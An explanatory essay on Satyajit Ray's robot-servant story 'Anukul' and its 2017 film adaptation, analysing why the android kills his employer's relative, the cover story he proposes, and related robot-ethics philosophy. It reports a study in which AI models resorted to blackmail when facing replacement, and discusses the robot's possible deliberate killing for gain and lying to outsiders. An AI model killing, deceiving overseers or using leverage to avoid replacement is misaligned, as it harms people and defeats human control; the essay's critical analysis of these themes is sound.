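# Satyajit Ray's "Anukul" and the ethics of robot servants

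## What happens in "Anukul", and why does the robot kill?

"Anukul" is a short story by the Bengali writer and film-maker Satyajit Ray about a robot servant in Calcutta who kills his employer's uncle. Ray (1921–1992) made his name as a director with *Pather Panchali* in 1955 and received an Oscar for lifetime achievement in the year he died. He also wrote detective stories, ghost stories and science fiction, mostly for young readers, and in 1961 he revived *Sandesh*, the children's magazine his grandfather had founded. His writing is much less familiar outside India than his films, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Ray, Satyajit*.

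Anukul, the title character, is an android, a robot that looks human. The statistician Biswas writes in *Satyajit Ray's timeless AI conundrum still echoes in today's world*, a 2025 newspaper column, that Anukul's name means "favourable or conducive". Biswas thinks Sujoy Ghosh's 2017 film of the story is about building machines that are favourable to human values. Researchers now call this kind of problem alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what people want, within the limits they would set. In Ray's story, the name raises the question of whom Anukul is favourable to. His employer, a businessman called Nikunja Babu ("Babu" is roughly "Mr"), treats him courteously and benefits greatly from him. Nikunja's uncle, Nibaran Banerjee, is the man who dies.

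### 1976 or 1986?

Sources give two dates for the story. Gopa Majumdar's English translation, which Penguin published in 2012 in Ray's *The Collected Short Stories*, ends with the note "First published in Bengali in 1986". Biswas dates the story to 1976 and values the inheritance "in the 1976 economy".

1986 is a much more likely date for the story than 1976. Nikunja takes his new servant home in a Maruti van, and Maruti did not sell cars to the public until the 1980s, so Ray could not have written that sentence in 1976 unless Majumdar modernised the vehicle. The order of the book also supports the later date, since the story just before "Anukul" is also dated 1986, and two of the four after it are dated 1988 and 1990.

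Ray's short stories usually appeared in Bengali in volumes of about a dozen. The dates in Parabaas' *Bibliography of Satyajit Ray* suggest that "Anukul" first appeared in book form in *Eker Pithe Dui* (1988), but this is a guess. The story should certainly be in *Galpa 101* (2001), which collects all Ray's stories outside his two long series, about the detective Feluda and the scientist Professor Shonku. It is unclear which magazine printed it first.

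### The story

Nikunja has always wanted a mechanical servant, and his business has lately done well enough to pay for one. At a robot agency in Chowringhee, in central Calcutta, he looks over Anukul, a robot who looks like a pleasant young man of about twenty-two and wears a striped shirt and black shorts. The man behind the counter explains the terms. Anukul can wash, clean, make beds, make tea and open doors and windows, but he cannot cook, and Nikunja must not send him out shopping. Anukul expects people to say "please" and "thank you".

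Nikunja asks the supplier whether Anukul is bad-tempered. The supplier replies that he gets angry only if someone raises a hand to him. If someone slaps him, the supplier says, Anukul will take revenge, perhaps with the middle finger of his right hand, which can give a high-voltage shock. Nikunja asks whether the shock can kill, and the supplier answers, "Certainly." He adds that the law can do nothing, because nobody can punish a robot as they would a human being, and that no such case has come up so far. Nikunja then asks whether the robot sleeps at night.

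Nikunja also asks whether Anukul has a mind. The supplier says that some robots can at times feel and understand things that people cannot, that others are less sensitive, and that which kind a customer gets is a matter of luck. Nikunja then asks Anukul if he has any objection to the job. "Why should I object?" says Anukul. Nikunja writes a cheque. He is hiring Anukul for 2,000 rupees a month, and the agency will take the robot back if the payments stop.

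Anukul serves Nikunja very well at home in Salt Lake, a suburb of the city. When Nikunja asks whether the bath water is ready, Anukul brings the water, then soap and a towel, then Nikunja's clothes and shoes. Soon he is doing things without being told, and Nikunja concludes that he has hired one of the gifted robots. Anukul can talk about sport, cinema, theatre and literature, and seems better informed than Nikunja on most of them. One night Nikunja creeps up to see whether Anukul really stays awake, and Anukul asks if he wants anything.

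The only friction comes from Vinay Pakrashi, one of the friends who drop in for cards, who is habitually rude to his own servants. When he speaks harshly to Anukul, Anukul calmly calls him "old boy" and tells him to expect rudeness in return for rudeness, and Vinay does not do it again.

Within a year of Anukul's arrival, Nikunja makes some bad business decisions and money runs short. His uncle Nibaran then arrives from Chandan Nagar, where he has been bored on his own. Nibaran is an irascible old lawyer who is said to have made a great deal of money and never to spend it. He is the last survivor of Nikunja's three uncles, and Nikunja's father died long ago. Ray remarks drily that the visit did nothing to improve the nephew's finances. The card evenings stop because it would be improper to play poker in front of an uncle and because Nikunja can no longer afford to lose.

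Nibaran is polite at first and says "please" when he asks for hot water. He admits that the robot is an excellent worker, but he can't stand having to mind his manners with a servant. When he misquotes some lines from the Gita, the Hindu scripture, Anukul corrects him. Nibaran complains to his nephew, Nikunja, that he wanted to give the robot "a tight slap" and only just held back. Nikunja tells him never to raise his hand, because the effect could be disastrous, but doesn't mention that it could be fatal. He says it would be best to keep silent when Anukul is around.

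The business keeps shrinking. When Nikunja finally tells Anukul, he finds that Anukul already knows. Nikunja says he does not want to part with Anukul but may have to. "Let me think about it," says Anukul, who wants to see whether there is a solution. Nikunja points out that running a business is hardly Anukul's line of work, and Anukul asks to be allowed to try.

Two months later, on a Sunday of pouring rain, Nikunja has worked out that he can keep Anukul for at most another two months, and he has begun looking for a human replacement. Anukul comes in and says that there has been an accident. Nikunja's uncle Nibaran was standing at the window singing a song about the rain by Rabindranath Tagore, Bengal's most revered poet. He got some words wrong, and Anukul "felt obliged" to correct him. Nibaran slapped Anukul, who killed him with a high-voltage shock. Anukul adds that there was a clap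 of thunder at the same moment, and Nikunja agrees that he heard it. Anukul says there is therefore no need to tell people how Nibaran really died. When Nikunja begins to say "But", Anukul tells him not to worry and says, "This will do you a lot of good."

Two days later, the uncle's lawyer calls to say that Nibaran has left everything, a little more than a million rupees, to his nephew. The story ends with that figure. It shows no police or funeral, and Nikunja says nothing more.

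### Revenge, as advertised

The simplest explanation is that the supplier described the product accurately. He warned that Anukul would avenge a slap with an electric shock, possibly a fatal one, and Anukul reports doing this. Anukul even echoes the warning when he says he had to retaliate against the old man. The scene with Vinay also fits, since it shows Anukul treating people as they treat him.

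Anukul's claim that Nibaran slapped him has some independent support. Nibaran had told his nephew that he wanted to hit Anukul after the robot corrected him about the Gita. In Anukul's account of the Sunday, he corrected Nibaran again, this time about Tagore, and Nibaran lost his temper and slapped him. Anyone who had heard Nibaran complain would find this easy to believe.

Killing a man for a slap is out of proportion, whereas Anukul had matched Vinay's offence exactly by threatening rude words in return for rude words. The supplier said only that Anukul "might" use the finger and that the shock can kill, which leaves room for a milder one. Ray never says whether Anukul can set the strength, so Anukul's "had to" may reflect how his makers built him or may be an excuse.

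Dhokiya (2025) discusses four of Ray's science-fiction stories in *The Post-humanistic Turmoil*. The article reads the killing as an example of technology becoming dangerous to people and concludes that technology must be a "Server" and never the "Controller". This reading rests on a summary that misstates parts of the story. Dhokiya says that Nikunja owns the robot, though he only hires him, and attributes the supplier's lines about physical assault to Nikunja. More seriously, Dhokiya writes that Anukul can give the shock "if not treated politely". In Ray's story, Anukul only answers sharply when Vinay is rude, and the shock is reserved for people who hit him.

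Dhokiya also leaves out the failing business, the thunder, the line "This will do you a lot of good" and the inheritance. Without them, revenge is the only motive left. But they make up most of the second half of the story, and an author who wanted a simple tale of an insulted machine would not have needed them.

### The money

Nikunja can pay for two more months at 2,000 rupees a month, so he has about 4,000 rupees to spare. The legacy would cover the hire charge for the rest of his life. Ray puts it at a "little more than a million" rupees, and a million would pay for 500 months, or more than forty-one years. Biswas gives the figure as 11.5 lakh (1.15 million) rupees, which fits Ray's description and would pay for 575 months, or nearly forty-eight years.

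Anukul had promised to look for a solution, and he brought one about himself. Biswas gets the order of events slightly wrong, and the order matters. In the column, Nikunja confides his worries, Anukul starts working on them, and then the uncle comes to visit, which makes the rich relative's arrival look like luck. In Ray's story, the uncle is already living in the house when Anukul says "Let me think about it". Whatever Anukul was thinking about for the next two months, he was living with an elderly miser who had one nephew close by.

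Two days before the lawyer calls, and before anyone has mentioned a will, Anukul tells Nikunja that the uncle's death will do him a lot of good. The remark could be innocent, since the death would end the quarrels and let the friends come back. But that seems too little to call "a lot of good", especially as Nikunja could no longer afford the card games. Ray's next sentence is "And so it did", followed at once by the lawyer and the million rupees, so the narrator, at least, understands the good to be money.

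Anukul would not have needed to see the will, because he could have guessed what it said. Nibaran was widely known to be wealthy and lived alone, and Ray mentions no wife or children. Anukul had also known about the business losses before anyone told him, and the supplier had said that some robots understand things people miss.

The remark shows that Anukul saw the benefit by the time he reported the death, but not why he gave the shock. He might have struck back instantly, as the supplier warned, and only afterwards noticed that his employer's difficulties were over. The earlier promise to find a solution makes this version harder to believe but doesn't rule it out.

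The thunder is suspicious in a similar way. If Anukul hit back by reflex, the clap was a coincidence, though a bad enough storm might make one possible. If he planned the death, the storm helped him, because lightning gives several seconds' warning of its thunder unless it strikes very close, and a man standing at a window in a storm is a plausible lightning victim. Anukul also begins by calling the death "an accident", which matches the version meant for other people but describes neither revenge nor a plan.

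Biswas considers both motives in the column, writing that Anukul "undoubtedly" solves the financial problem by killing Nibaran, although "apparently in retaliation". The evidence fits that reading. The story gives much less support to Biswas's further description of Anukul as a machine that has become a sentient being "with goals and aspirations". Ray never shows Anukul wanting anything for himself beyond decent manners. Anukul does not ask to stay, and it is Nikunja who says that he does not want them to part. The killing does protect Anukul's place in the house, since the agency would otherwise have collected him within about two months, but it protects Nikunja's comfort equally, so this benefit does not show whether Anukul acted from devotion or self-interest.

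### The only witness

Anukul is the only source for the slap. Nibaran is dead, and Nikunja, who was in another room with the newspaper, can confirm only the thunder. Biswas and Dhokiya both treat the slap as a fact, as most readers probably do on a first reading. Ray could have had Nikunja witness it, but he chose to have Anukul report it in the same conversation in which Anukul suggests a cover story.

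So perhaps there was no slap, and Anukul killed Nibaran for the money. He would then have used the supplier's warning as his excuse, knowing that Nikunja had heard it in the shop and would accept it. The excuse would have been for Nikunja, since the police could not act against Anukul anyway. Nikunja might tolerate a robot that defends itself, but he would surely hesitate to keep one that kills relatives for their estates.

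There are decent reasons to doubt this. Anukul volunteers the worst fact, that he electrocuted the man, when he could have blamed the lightning. It would be odd to confess to the killing and lie about the provocation. Ray doesn't show him lying anywhere else in the story, though he comes close when he keeps the cause of death from outsiders. The supplier also said that Anukul would be troublesome *only* if someone raised a hand to him. If that is right, he could not have killed without being struck first. But the supplier had a business interest in saying so, and by his own account nobody had ever tested it.

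The word "only" could also explain the two-month delay. If Anukul could strike only when struck, he would have had to wait until Nibaran lost his temper, whereas a robot free to kill for money had no reason to let two more rent payments go by. This suggests a reading, allowed by Ray's text, that falls between revenge and murder: Nibaran did slap Anukul, but Anukul deliberately provoked him. Anukul had seen Nibaran bristle over the Gita, yet he kept correcting him, this time when they were alone at a window during a thunderstorm.

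Nothing in the story proves that Anukul provoked the slap on purpose. He may simply be a pedant who cannot let a misquoted line of Tagore go by. But deliberate provocation accounts for more of the details than the other explanations do. It is consistent with what the supplier said, and it explains the promise to think, the wait, and the confident remark about the good to come. It does require Anukul to be cleverer, and a good deal colder, than his manners suggest. An invented slap would explain the money and the remark equally well, but it would make the supplier wrong and Anukul a liar, and little in the story supports either. If he acted only out of revenge, the ending looks like luck.

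## What does the story suggest about obedience, mistreatment and the rights of machines?

When "Anukul" came out, science fiction readers already had a famous standard for how a robot servant should behave. The American writer Isaac Asimov set out three laws of robotics in 1942 and based much of his robot fiction on the ways they can go wrong. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human or, by doing nothing, to let one come to harm. The Second Law requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First. The Third Law requires it to protect its own existence unless that conflicts with the other two.

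The supplier's warning amounts to a rule that Anukul may retaliate, which conflicts with Asimov's First Law because that law puts any human life above a robot's safety. The Third Law, on self-preservation, would not excuse the killing either, since an old man's slap does not threaten Anukul's existence. He kills over something closer to dignity, which Asimov's laws do not cover. He comes close to full compliance with the Second Law, on obedience, because he talks back but never refuses an order.

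Nobody orders Anukul to leave Nibaran alone, though. Nikunja only warns his uncle about the robot. One of Asimov's robots would not have needed such an order, but Nikunja knew that Anukul could kill, and giving the order still seems not to occur to him. We can't know whether Anukul would have obeyed it.

### Helping without limits

A servant can also do harm by serving too well. In Ray's story another Calcutta employer, Mr Mansukhani, praises his robot Jeevanlal for doing everything immediately, "just as he's told". Anukul also works out what a request is for, as he did with the bath water. This is much of why he is a pleasure to have in the house, but it also means that he chooses how to achieve that purpose.

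When Anukul offers to look for a way out of the money trouble, Nikunja says, "All right." Anukul could suggest cutting costs, finding new customers or asking a rich uncle for a loan. Killing the uncle would also solve the problem, and more effectively than most other options. A human clerk given the same task would rule out murder without consciously considering it, and Nikunja assumes that Anukul will too.

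Alignment researchers worry about the gap between the goals people state and the limits they leave out, mostly because other people already share those limits. A machine that is good at reaching goals may not share them, and the better it is, the more methods it will find that nobody thought to forbid. How far this applies to Anukul depends on how one reads the death. If he was only retaliating, his helpfulness did not cause the death, and the fault lies in the rule that allows him to retaliate.

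*Polite Machines and Anxious Humans* (2026), an article on the story and the film, also emphasizes human responsibility. It presents Ray's robot as courteous and ethically responsive, and attributes the death in the film to people handing over ethical judgment without thinking rather than to a rebellion by the machine. The article draws on the philosopher Luciano Floridi's information ethics and N. Katherine Hayles's work on the posthuman, and concludes that the effects of AI depend less on how sophisticated the machines are than on how morally prepared a society is to use them.

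Nikunja's "All right" is good evidence for the point about handing over judgment. The article's conclusion fits Anukul less well. A better-prepared Nikunja might have set some limits, but the designers had still given a house servant a finger that can electrocute people. The article does count designers among the responsible humans, but in this story they deserve more of the blame than Nikunja, who hired the robot.

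Anukul also acts while facing replacement, a situation comparable to one tested in real AI systems. *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) reports a study by the AI company Anthropic in which leading models resorted to blackmail at rates of up to 96% when their goals or existence were threatened. The similarity is limited. When Nikunja warns Anukul that he may have to go, Anukul says "Yes, sir" rather than threatening him, and Nikunja ends up a million rupees richer. Returning to the agency also would not obviously end Anukul's existence, since the agency could hire him out to someone else.

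After the death, Nikunja has a secret and an inheritance, and his robot, Anukul, knows about both. That puts Nikunja in an uncomfortable position, since he would need some courage to send the robot back to the shop. Ray gives no sign that Anukul sees the situation this way.

### Could a machine's self-defence be justified?

Anukul handles Vinay Pakrashi's rudeness well, and nobody gets hurt. Today's chatbots are much meeker. In the essay *Rudeness Without Reckoning* (Cambridge University Press, 2025), a user who barks orders at chatbots without a "please" complains that they just apologise and try again with endless patience. There are many possible responses between that and a fatal electric shock.

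People usually accept violence in self-defence only if it answers an unjust attack that is under way or imminent, nothing milder would stop the attack, and the harm is proportionate to the threat. Even if Anukul is the kind of being who can have a right to defend himself, the shock he gives Nibaran doesn't meet these conditions. By his own account the slap had already landed, and he describes the shock as paying Nibaran back, which is revenge. If he feared a second slap, he could have walked away from an old man or called Nikunja from the other room. The shock was also out of proportion to a slap.

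Anukul's case is even weaker because he may not be capable of being wronged. In *Debatable AI Persons*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel imagines AI systems with a 15% chance of being conscious persons. If people treated these systems as full equals, rescuers in an emergency would have to save two of them and let one human die, even though the two are most likely ordinary artefacts. Anukul too may be only an appliance, yet he avenged an insult to himself by killing Nibaran, who for all his faults was certainly a person.

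Anukul, however, has no way out. A human servant can at least try to leave a house where someone hits him. The supplier says that Anukul can't even go out to do the shopping, and he sits in a corner all night. A machine that might be wronged plausibly needs some way to escape, but it doesn't need a weapon. In *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010), the computer scientist Joanna Bryson suggests that a robot could detect and report ill-treatment, and perhaps avoid the abuser until its owner knows. She sees no reason to make the robot suffer to get this behaviour. Under that design, Anukul would have reported Nibaran's slap and then kept away from him.

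In August 2025 Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, two versions of its real AI chatbot, the ability to end a conversation in its consumer chat interfaces, according to the company's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025). Anthropic says it is highly uncertain whether Claude has any moral status, and it wants to take easy precautions in case it does. In tests before release, Claude Opus 4 had shown a strong preference against harmful tasks and a pattern of "apparent distress" with users who sought harmful content. In simulations, it also tended to end such conversations when it could.

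Anthropic allows Claude to end a conversation only as a last resort, after several attempts to redirect the user have failed, or when the user asks it to. Claude must not do so when users might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. After Claude ends a conversation, the user can immediately start a new one or edit earlier messages in the old one. The Decoder's *Claude models can now end conversations with abusive users* describes a reporter's attempt to trigger the feature, in which Claude kept chatting.

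Anthropic called the feature an ongoing experiment. It is a far better answer to mistreatment than Anukul's, mainly because a mistake does much less harm. If the machine turns out to feel nothing, an abusive user has needlessly lost one chat thread, whereas in Anukul's case a man has needlessly died. The feature also puts human safety first, much as Asimov's laws do, since Claude won't end a conversation with a user in danger, however unpleasant it becomes.

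### "Why should I object?"

This leaves open whether anyone should build a servant like Anukul at all. In the shop, Nikunja asks him, "you have no objection to working for me, have you?" and Anukul replies, "Why should I object?" The question is a leading one, Nikunja asks it in front of the man who is hiring the robot out, and nobody says what would happen if Anukul did object. Philosophers disagree about how much weight to give such an answer.

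Bryson would give it no weight. The title *Robots Should Be Slaves* is deliberately provocative, and Bryson explains that "slaves" means "servants you own", not people you own. People decide what a robot wants, so a robot can mind frustration only if someone has programmed it to. When owners treat robots as persons, they spend time and money on them that should go to human beings, and companies and armies can blame a machine for their own decisions.

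Bryson therefore argues that builders have a duty to make robots to which nobody owes anything. They should back up each robot's memory elsewhere, mass-produce its body and avoid a human shape if they can, so that no one hesitates over whether to save a person or a robot from a burning building. Anukul, with his neat side parting, his half smile and his insistence on "please", is close to the kind of robot Bryson tells builders not to make.

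One objection is that a robot might really have feelings, in which case owning it looks like slavery. In a 2016 update to the blog post *Clones should not be slaves*, Bryson (2015) agrees that nobody should own a being that matters morally, and argues that because people will own whatever they manufacture, they should not manufacture such beings.

This is sensible advice if builders can tell which machines to avoid. Anukul's suppliers can't, since they say that whether a robot is sensitive is a matter of luck. Real builders may not be able to either. Schwitzgebel argues in *AI and Consciousness* (2026) that people will make thousands or millions of disputably conscious systems before they know whether any of them is conscious. Bryson's rule also does little to help Nikunja, who already has Anukul at home.

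In *Designing People to Serve*, the philosopher Steve Petersen (2011) is much readier to take Anukul at his word. He thinks that people could one day build robots who are persons in every morally relevant way, and that it might still be fine to have them do the laundry. Just as evolution made humans enjoy a good meal, an engineer could make a robot get the same pleasure from folded sheets, so that it would be doing what it likes when it did the laundry.

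Petersen imagines a "Person-o-Matic", a machine that makes people to order. One button makes an ordinary person, another makes someone who dislikes tobacco and loves mathematics, another makes someone who loves helping everybody, and the most controversial buttons make someone who loves laundry. For each button, Petersen asks what would make pressing it wrong. Natural selection might, over millions of years, produce humans who love helping others, and giving birth to one would not be wrong, so Petersen asks why it would be wrong to build an exact copy.

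Petersen answers three objections to the laundry button:

- **The robot would lack autonomy.** It would be as free as people are with their own built-in appetites, provided that it could reason its way out of them. If it did, forcing it to carry on would be wrong.
- **Its life would be poor.** A robot with grander tastes would have been a different individual, so the laundry robot has not lost a better life. Adding a worthwhile life to the world is not wrong just because better ones are possible.
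- **People would grow callous towards humans who dislike such work.** Petersen thinks that education can deal with this, since most people can grasp that tastes differ.

Even so, Petersen admits to a lingering sense that something is "ethically fishy".

Anukul's servitude is partly defensible on this view, since Ray says that he does everything willingly. But Petersen also says that designing a person with a strong desire to kill or inflict pain would be wrong on just about any ethical view. Anukul's disposition to electrocute anyone who slaps him is not quite a desire to kill, because it is triggered only when someone hits him, but it is close enough that his makers could not use Petersen's argument to defend it. The agency's terms, as far as Ray gives them, also make no provision for a robot who changes his mind.

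Schwitzgebel and the philosopher Mara Garza disagree with Petersen. In *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom* (2020), they describe Robo-Jeeves, a butler who would gladly burn off his legs to make his owner smile. They grant that he may be happy, but object that he deserves to count as his owner's equal and does not see himself as one. If the owner changes his mind for no reason, Robo-Jeeves has to change his too, while the owner's wishes never depend on Robo-Jeeves's in the same way. If a bomb shelter had room for only one of them, the owner would get the place.

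Schwitzgebel and Garza propose that any AI deserving human-level consideration should have a proper sense of its own worth and a real chance, over time, to explore other values and perhaps adopt them. They concede that such a machine would be less useful and more dangerous than an obedient one, and that it might be wiser never to build it.

Anukul has far more self-respect than Robo-Jeeves. He expects good manners and won't put up with a slap. He then kills a man, but this doesn't count against the kind of self-respect that Schwitzgebel and Garza have in mind. They mean a belief in equal worth, which Anukul lacks despite his pride. A robot with that belief would have to value Nibaran's life as much as his own.

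Anukul does worse on the chance to explore other values. He knows a lot about theatre and literature, but there is no sign that he has ever tried a life other than service. When he asks "Why should I object?", he could be sincere and have nothing to compare the job to.

In *Against Willing Servitude* (2024), the philosopher Adam Bales argues that creating willing servants would damage their autonomy, even if they were happy, never acted immorally and could leave whenever they liked. Their wishes would all derive from someone else's, and they would have those wishes because it suited their makers. Bales borrows a story in which a dean hypnotises Beth, an easygoing student, into having the same drive as Ann, an industrious one. The two students then want the same things, but only Ann seems to be running her own life.

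The dispute with Petersen is about whether a desire's history matters once the desire exists. Petersen's exact copies are meant to show that it doesn't, and the example of Beth is meant to show that it does. But the dean overwrote wishes Beth already had, so her case is a weaker guide to a robot that never had other wishes. Bales assumes that a desire's history can matter and acknowledges that this is controversial.

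Anukul's reply in the shop is poor evidence on either view, because his makers made him likely to give that answer and he has no obvious way to say no. Nikunja could ask him again after a few months at home, but he never does.

### Immunity without rights

A machine's "rights" can refer to its status as a moral patient or as a legal person, and the two are easy to confuse. A moral patient is a being that can be wronged, so its treatment matters for its own sake. Most people think this is true of a dog, although a dog cannot sign a contract. A legal person is an entity that the law treats as able to hold rights and duties, such as a company, although nobody thinks a company can feel pain. Schwitzgebel and Garza use "rights" for AI to mean moral patiency.

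Ray leaves it uncertain whether Anukul is a moral patient. Mansukhani is convinced that Jeevanlal has "a real brain and a heart" because the robot does as he is told, but a washing machine also follows instructions. Anukul's independence is better evidence of a mind, though not necessarily of feelings. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Full Rights Dilemma*, would call Anukul's personhood "debatable", because it is reasonable both to think that he might be a person and to doubt it.

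Anukul's legal position is much clearer. The law cannot punish him, but he has no rights either. The agency will take him back if the rent stops, whatever he wants. His only protections are the rules that he must be treated courteously and not hit, and he enforces the second himself, since nobody else will. This leaves Nibaran, a retired lawyer, at the mercy of a servant whom the law cannot punish.

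The supplier is wrong, however, to suggest that the law can therefore do nothing. A court can pursue the company that built a lift, even though it can't jail the lift. Bryson argues that robots should be treated like other tools, with the operator normally responsible for any damage and the manufacturer potentially responsible if poor manufacturing caused it. This principle is hard to apply to Anukul because he worked as advertised. His maker gave him a lethal finger, and the agency knew about it and hired him out to a private house anyway. Nikunja never told his uncle that the shock could kill. The maker and the agency seem more to blame than Nikunja, at least until he goes along with the cover story.

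Under recent laws, too, responsibility seems to fall on the people behind the machine. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws that deny legal personhood to AI. India's Consumer Protection Act of 2019 allows claims against the maker, seller or service provider when a defective product causes harm, including when the defect is in the design. If a consumer dies, his heir can bring the claim, and Nibaran's heir is Nikunja.

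## What did Sujoy Ghosh's 2017 film change?

Sujoy Ghosh turned Ray's story into a 21-minute Hindi film, released free on YouTube in October 2017. Parambrata Chatterjee plays Anukul, Saurabh Shukla plays his employer, Nikunj Chaturvedi, and Kharaj Mukherjee plays Nikunj's cousin Ratan. The film star Amitabh Bachchan shared it on Twitter, and it passed 100,000 views within a day. Ghosh was best known for the 2012 thriller *Kahaani*, and he had been borrowing from Ray for years. *Sujoy Ghosh's short film Anukul demonstrates Satyajit Ray's influence* (Bhattacharya, 2017) points out that in one scene of *Kahaani* the heroine follows a procession from window to window, much as the heroine of Ray's *Charulata* follows a man in the street.

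Ghosh told Deodhar (2017), in *Jio MAMI 19th Mumbai Film Festival*, that "Anukul" had stayed with him because there was so much in it he didn't understand, including the word "android", which he had never heard. (Deodhar says he read it as a child, but he was about twenty in 1986, the more likely date of the story.) He also thought the story was still relevant, and said he had watched his elders worry that computers would take their jobs. That worry is much more prominent in his film than in Ray's story. Scroll calls the conflict between humans and machines Ghosh's main addition.

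### A cousin with a grievance

The film's Nikunj is a Hindi teacher who lives alone in Kolkata. He gets Anukul from a robot company in Chowringhee, as in the story, and pays in monthly instalments. The saleswoman tells him to use Anukul's name and not to call him "it". In Ray's story, the supplier explains the retaliation rule before Nikunj pays. Ghosh cuts away partway through the saleswoman's warning, and the audience learns about the electric shock only around the film's midpoint, according to Film Companion's *Anukul Short Film Review*.

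In the film, Ratan takes the place of the uncle in Ray's story. He has lost his job to a robot, and when he finds another robot doing his cousin Nikunj's housework, he hits Anukul on the head with a clothes iron. Anukul shuts down and has to go for repair. Kahlon (2020) writes in *Anukul review* that the attack makes Nikunj realise that his machine has certain rights.

Nothing like this happens in Ray's story, and it complicates the retaliation rule. An iron to the head is far worse than a slap, yet Ratan is unharmed. Perhaps the blow disabled Anukul before he could respond. Even so, the audience has seen one attack on Anukul end without a shock, which makes it a little harder to attribute the later death to reflex.

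### The lesson from the Gita

In Ray's story, Anukul corrects the uncle when he misquotes the Bhagavad Gita. In Ghosh's film, Anukul needs someone to explain it to him. Ghosh told Deodhar that Anukul is 72 hours old when he leaves the lab. Ghosh wanted the robot to learn as a child does, from scriptures, from what happens around him and from watching his elders.

The Gita is a dialogue within the epic *Mahabharata*. Two branches of a royal family are about to fight at Kurukshetra over a kingdom. Arjuna, a great archer, sees relatives and teachers in the opposing army and refuses to go on. A speaker in Annenberg Learner's *Invitation to World Literature* (2019) puts his dilemma this way, "How do I fight my cousins, my relatives, my teachers?" His charioteer, the god Krishna, answers that Arjuna is a warrior and that fighting a just war is a warrior's dharma, the duty or right conduct that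 belongs to his place and situation. Arjuna should therefore fight, without attachment to the results.

Anukul reads this and is puzzled. He notices that Krishna, being a god, survives even poison, and remarks that he too will never die. He then asks about Arjuna's other duty, the one he owes his brothers. The Statesman reports that Nikunj thinks for a few seconds before replying that duty changes with perspective. According to the blog post *Anukul: Film Analysis* (2021), which gives the fullest account of the film's scenes, Nikunj adds that duty is paramount and can justify even gruesome acts.

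Anukul then asks how anyone decides who is right "if two warriors have the same duty." Nikunj puts his hand on his heart. Diwakar (2019), in *Browning the Future*, takes the gesture to mean that conscience determines a person's duty.

The question is a good one because the warriors facing Arjuna have duties too. Even the teacher who trained him is bound to serve the king on the other side, so duty alone can't settle who should win. The epic's answer depends largely on the facts of the quarrel, in which the other side cheated Arjuna's family of its kingdom and then refused to make peace. Nikunj mentions none of this, and his own answer would have undermined Krishna's case, because Arjuna's heart was telling him *not* to fight and Krishna first responded by rebuking him for faint-heartedness.

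Later in the film, Nikunj teaches Anukul about lying. Human workers have formed a Human Servants Association to oppose the robots, and Nikunj tells its president that he has never hired a robot. Anukul asks him why he lied. According to *Anukul: Film Analysis*, Nikunj replies that conscience also tells people when to lie. Deodhar writes that Anukul has learnt to lie by the end of the film and does so for his owner's good.

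### Coffee for Ratan

Nikunj then loses his own job to a better-qualified robot and thinks about letting Anukul go. Ratan comes back drunk and says he has inherited a relative's fortune, none of which goes to Nikunj. Nikunj asks Anukul to fetch Ratan some coffee and goes into another room. After a burst of thunder, Ratan is dead.

The second assault seems to happen off screen. *Anukul: Film Analysis* notes that the audience knows of it only from Anukul, and raises the possibility that he made it up. Viewers' reviews on IMDb fit this reading. One viewer complains that the thunder comes from nowhere and that the robot's words about his violence are pretentious. Ghosh has therefore kept what makes Ray's ending so uncertain, with the employer next door, a convenient storm and a single witness. He also supplies an official cover story, in which a doctor attributes the death to a heart attack.

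A lawyer tells Nikunj that he is Ratan's next of kin and inherits 11.5 crore (115 million) rupees, about $1.8 million at the time. This is a hundred times the legacy in the story, which Biswas gives as 1.15 million rupees. Nikunj and Anukul look at each other, and Anukul smiles and rests his hand on his heart.

Anukul is repeating Nikunj's answer about the two warriors. The natural reading is that he consulted his conscience, as his teacher had told him to, and that it approved. This makes the death look more like a decision than it does in Ray's story, where Anukul says only that he had to retaliate. He still may not have planned it, because he could have struck back first and found the justification afterwards.

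Nikunj also looks worse than his counterpart in the story, who at least told his uncle never to raise a hand to the robot. The film's Nikunj knows that Ratan is drunk, has just become rich, and has already attacked Anukul once, but he gives Ratan no warning and sends the robot in with coffee. *Anukul: Film Analysis* interprets this as deliberate. One IMDb reviewer suggests that Nikunj improvised the plan, while another finds it unbelievable that he would leave the two alone together and blames careless writing.

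The coffee could be ordinary hospitality, and Nikunj's surprise at the size of the inheritance is slight evidence against a plot. But the case against him is good enough to cast doubt on the view in *Polite Machines and Anxious Humans* that the human fault was thoughtlessness, because if Nikunj did mean Ratan to provoke the robot, he had thought about it carefully.

### A rule and a principle

Ray's Anukul comes from the shop with a rule about people who hit him, and nobody in the story tries to teach him ethics. Ghosh keeps the rule and adds a moral education, which goes wrong in a way that is easy to follow:

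- Anukul says that his dharma is to serve his master.
- Nikunj tells him that duty can justify gruesome acts.
- When duties conflict, Anukul should look to his heart.
- Lying is acceptable if his conscience allows it.

Killing Ratan passes all of these tests. It rescues Nikunj from poverty, and Anukul evidently feels no objection in his heart. The lie to the authorities afterwards passes too. Nikunj surely never meant to permit murder, but nothing he teaches rules it out.

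The Gita is more restrictive than his version of it. Krishna tells Arjuna to act without attachment to what he might gain, whereas killing a man so that one's employer inherits is done for gain. Krishna's argument also relies on Arjuna being a warrior on a battlefield, and it would take much more argument to show that a housekeeper has a duty to electrocute a guest.

"Follow your heart" is tolerable advice for most adults because they already have a strong reluctance to kill. Anukul has only some conversations with a schoolteacher and the books in his library to guide him. Kahlon makes a similar point, writing that Anukul does what he thinks is right, "or rather what humans have him believe is right". Nikunja's mistake in Ray's story was not stating the limits. In the film, Nikunj does talk about right and wrong, but this may have made Anukul less safe.

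Göker (2025), in *Human-like Artificial Intelligence in Indian Cinema*, describes the film's Anukul as following a strict moral code, sometimes with violent results, and asks whether programmed ethics are more reliable or more dangerous than human ambiguity. "Strict" seems the wrong word, because a strict code would have forbidden killing people. Anukul instead learns human ambiguity from Nikunj, who improvises his moral guidance.

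### Two men out of work

In Ray's story, the employer runs short of money because he makes bad business decisions. In Ghosh's film, robots take both cousins' jobs, so Nikunj ends up in the same position as Ratan, with whom he had failed to sympathise. Göker reads the film partly as a criticism of class hierarchies and labour relations in India's service economy.

The Statesman credits the theme to Ray and links it to unemployment in 1970s Bengal, which Ray showed in his film *Jana Aranya* (1976). That link depends on the doubtful 1976 date for the story, and the emphasis on the theme is mostly Ghosh's.

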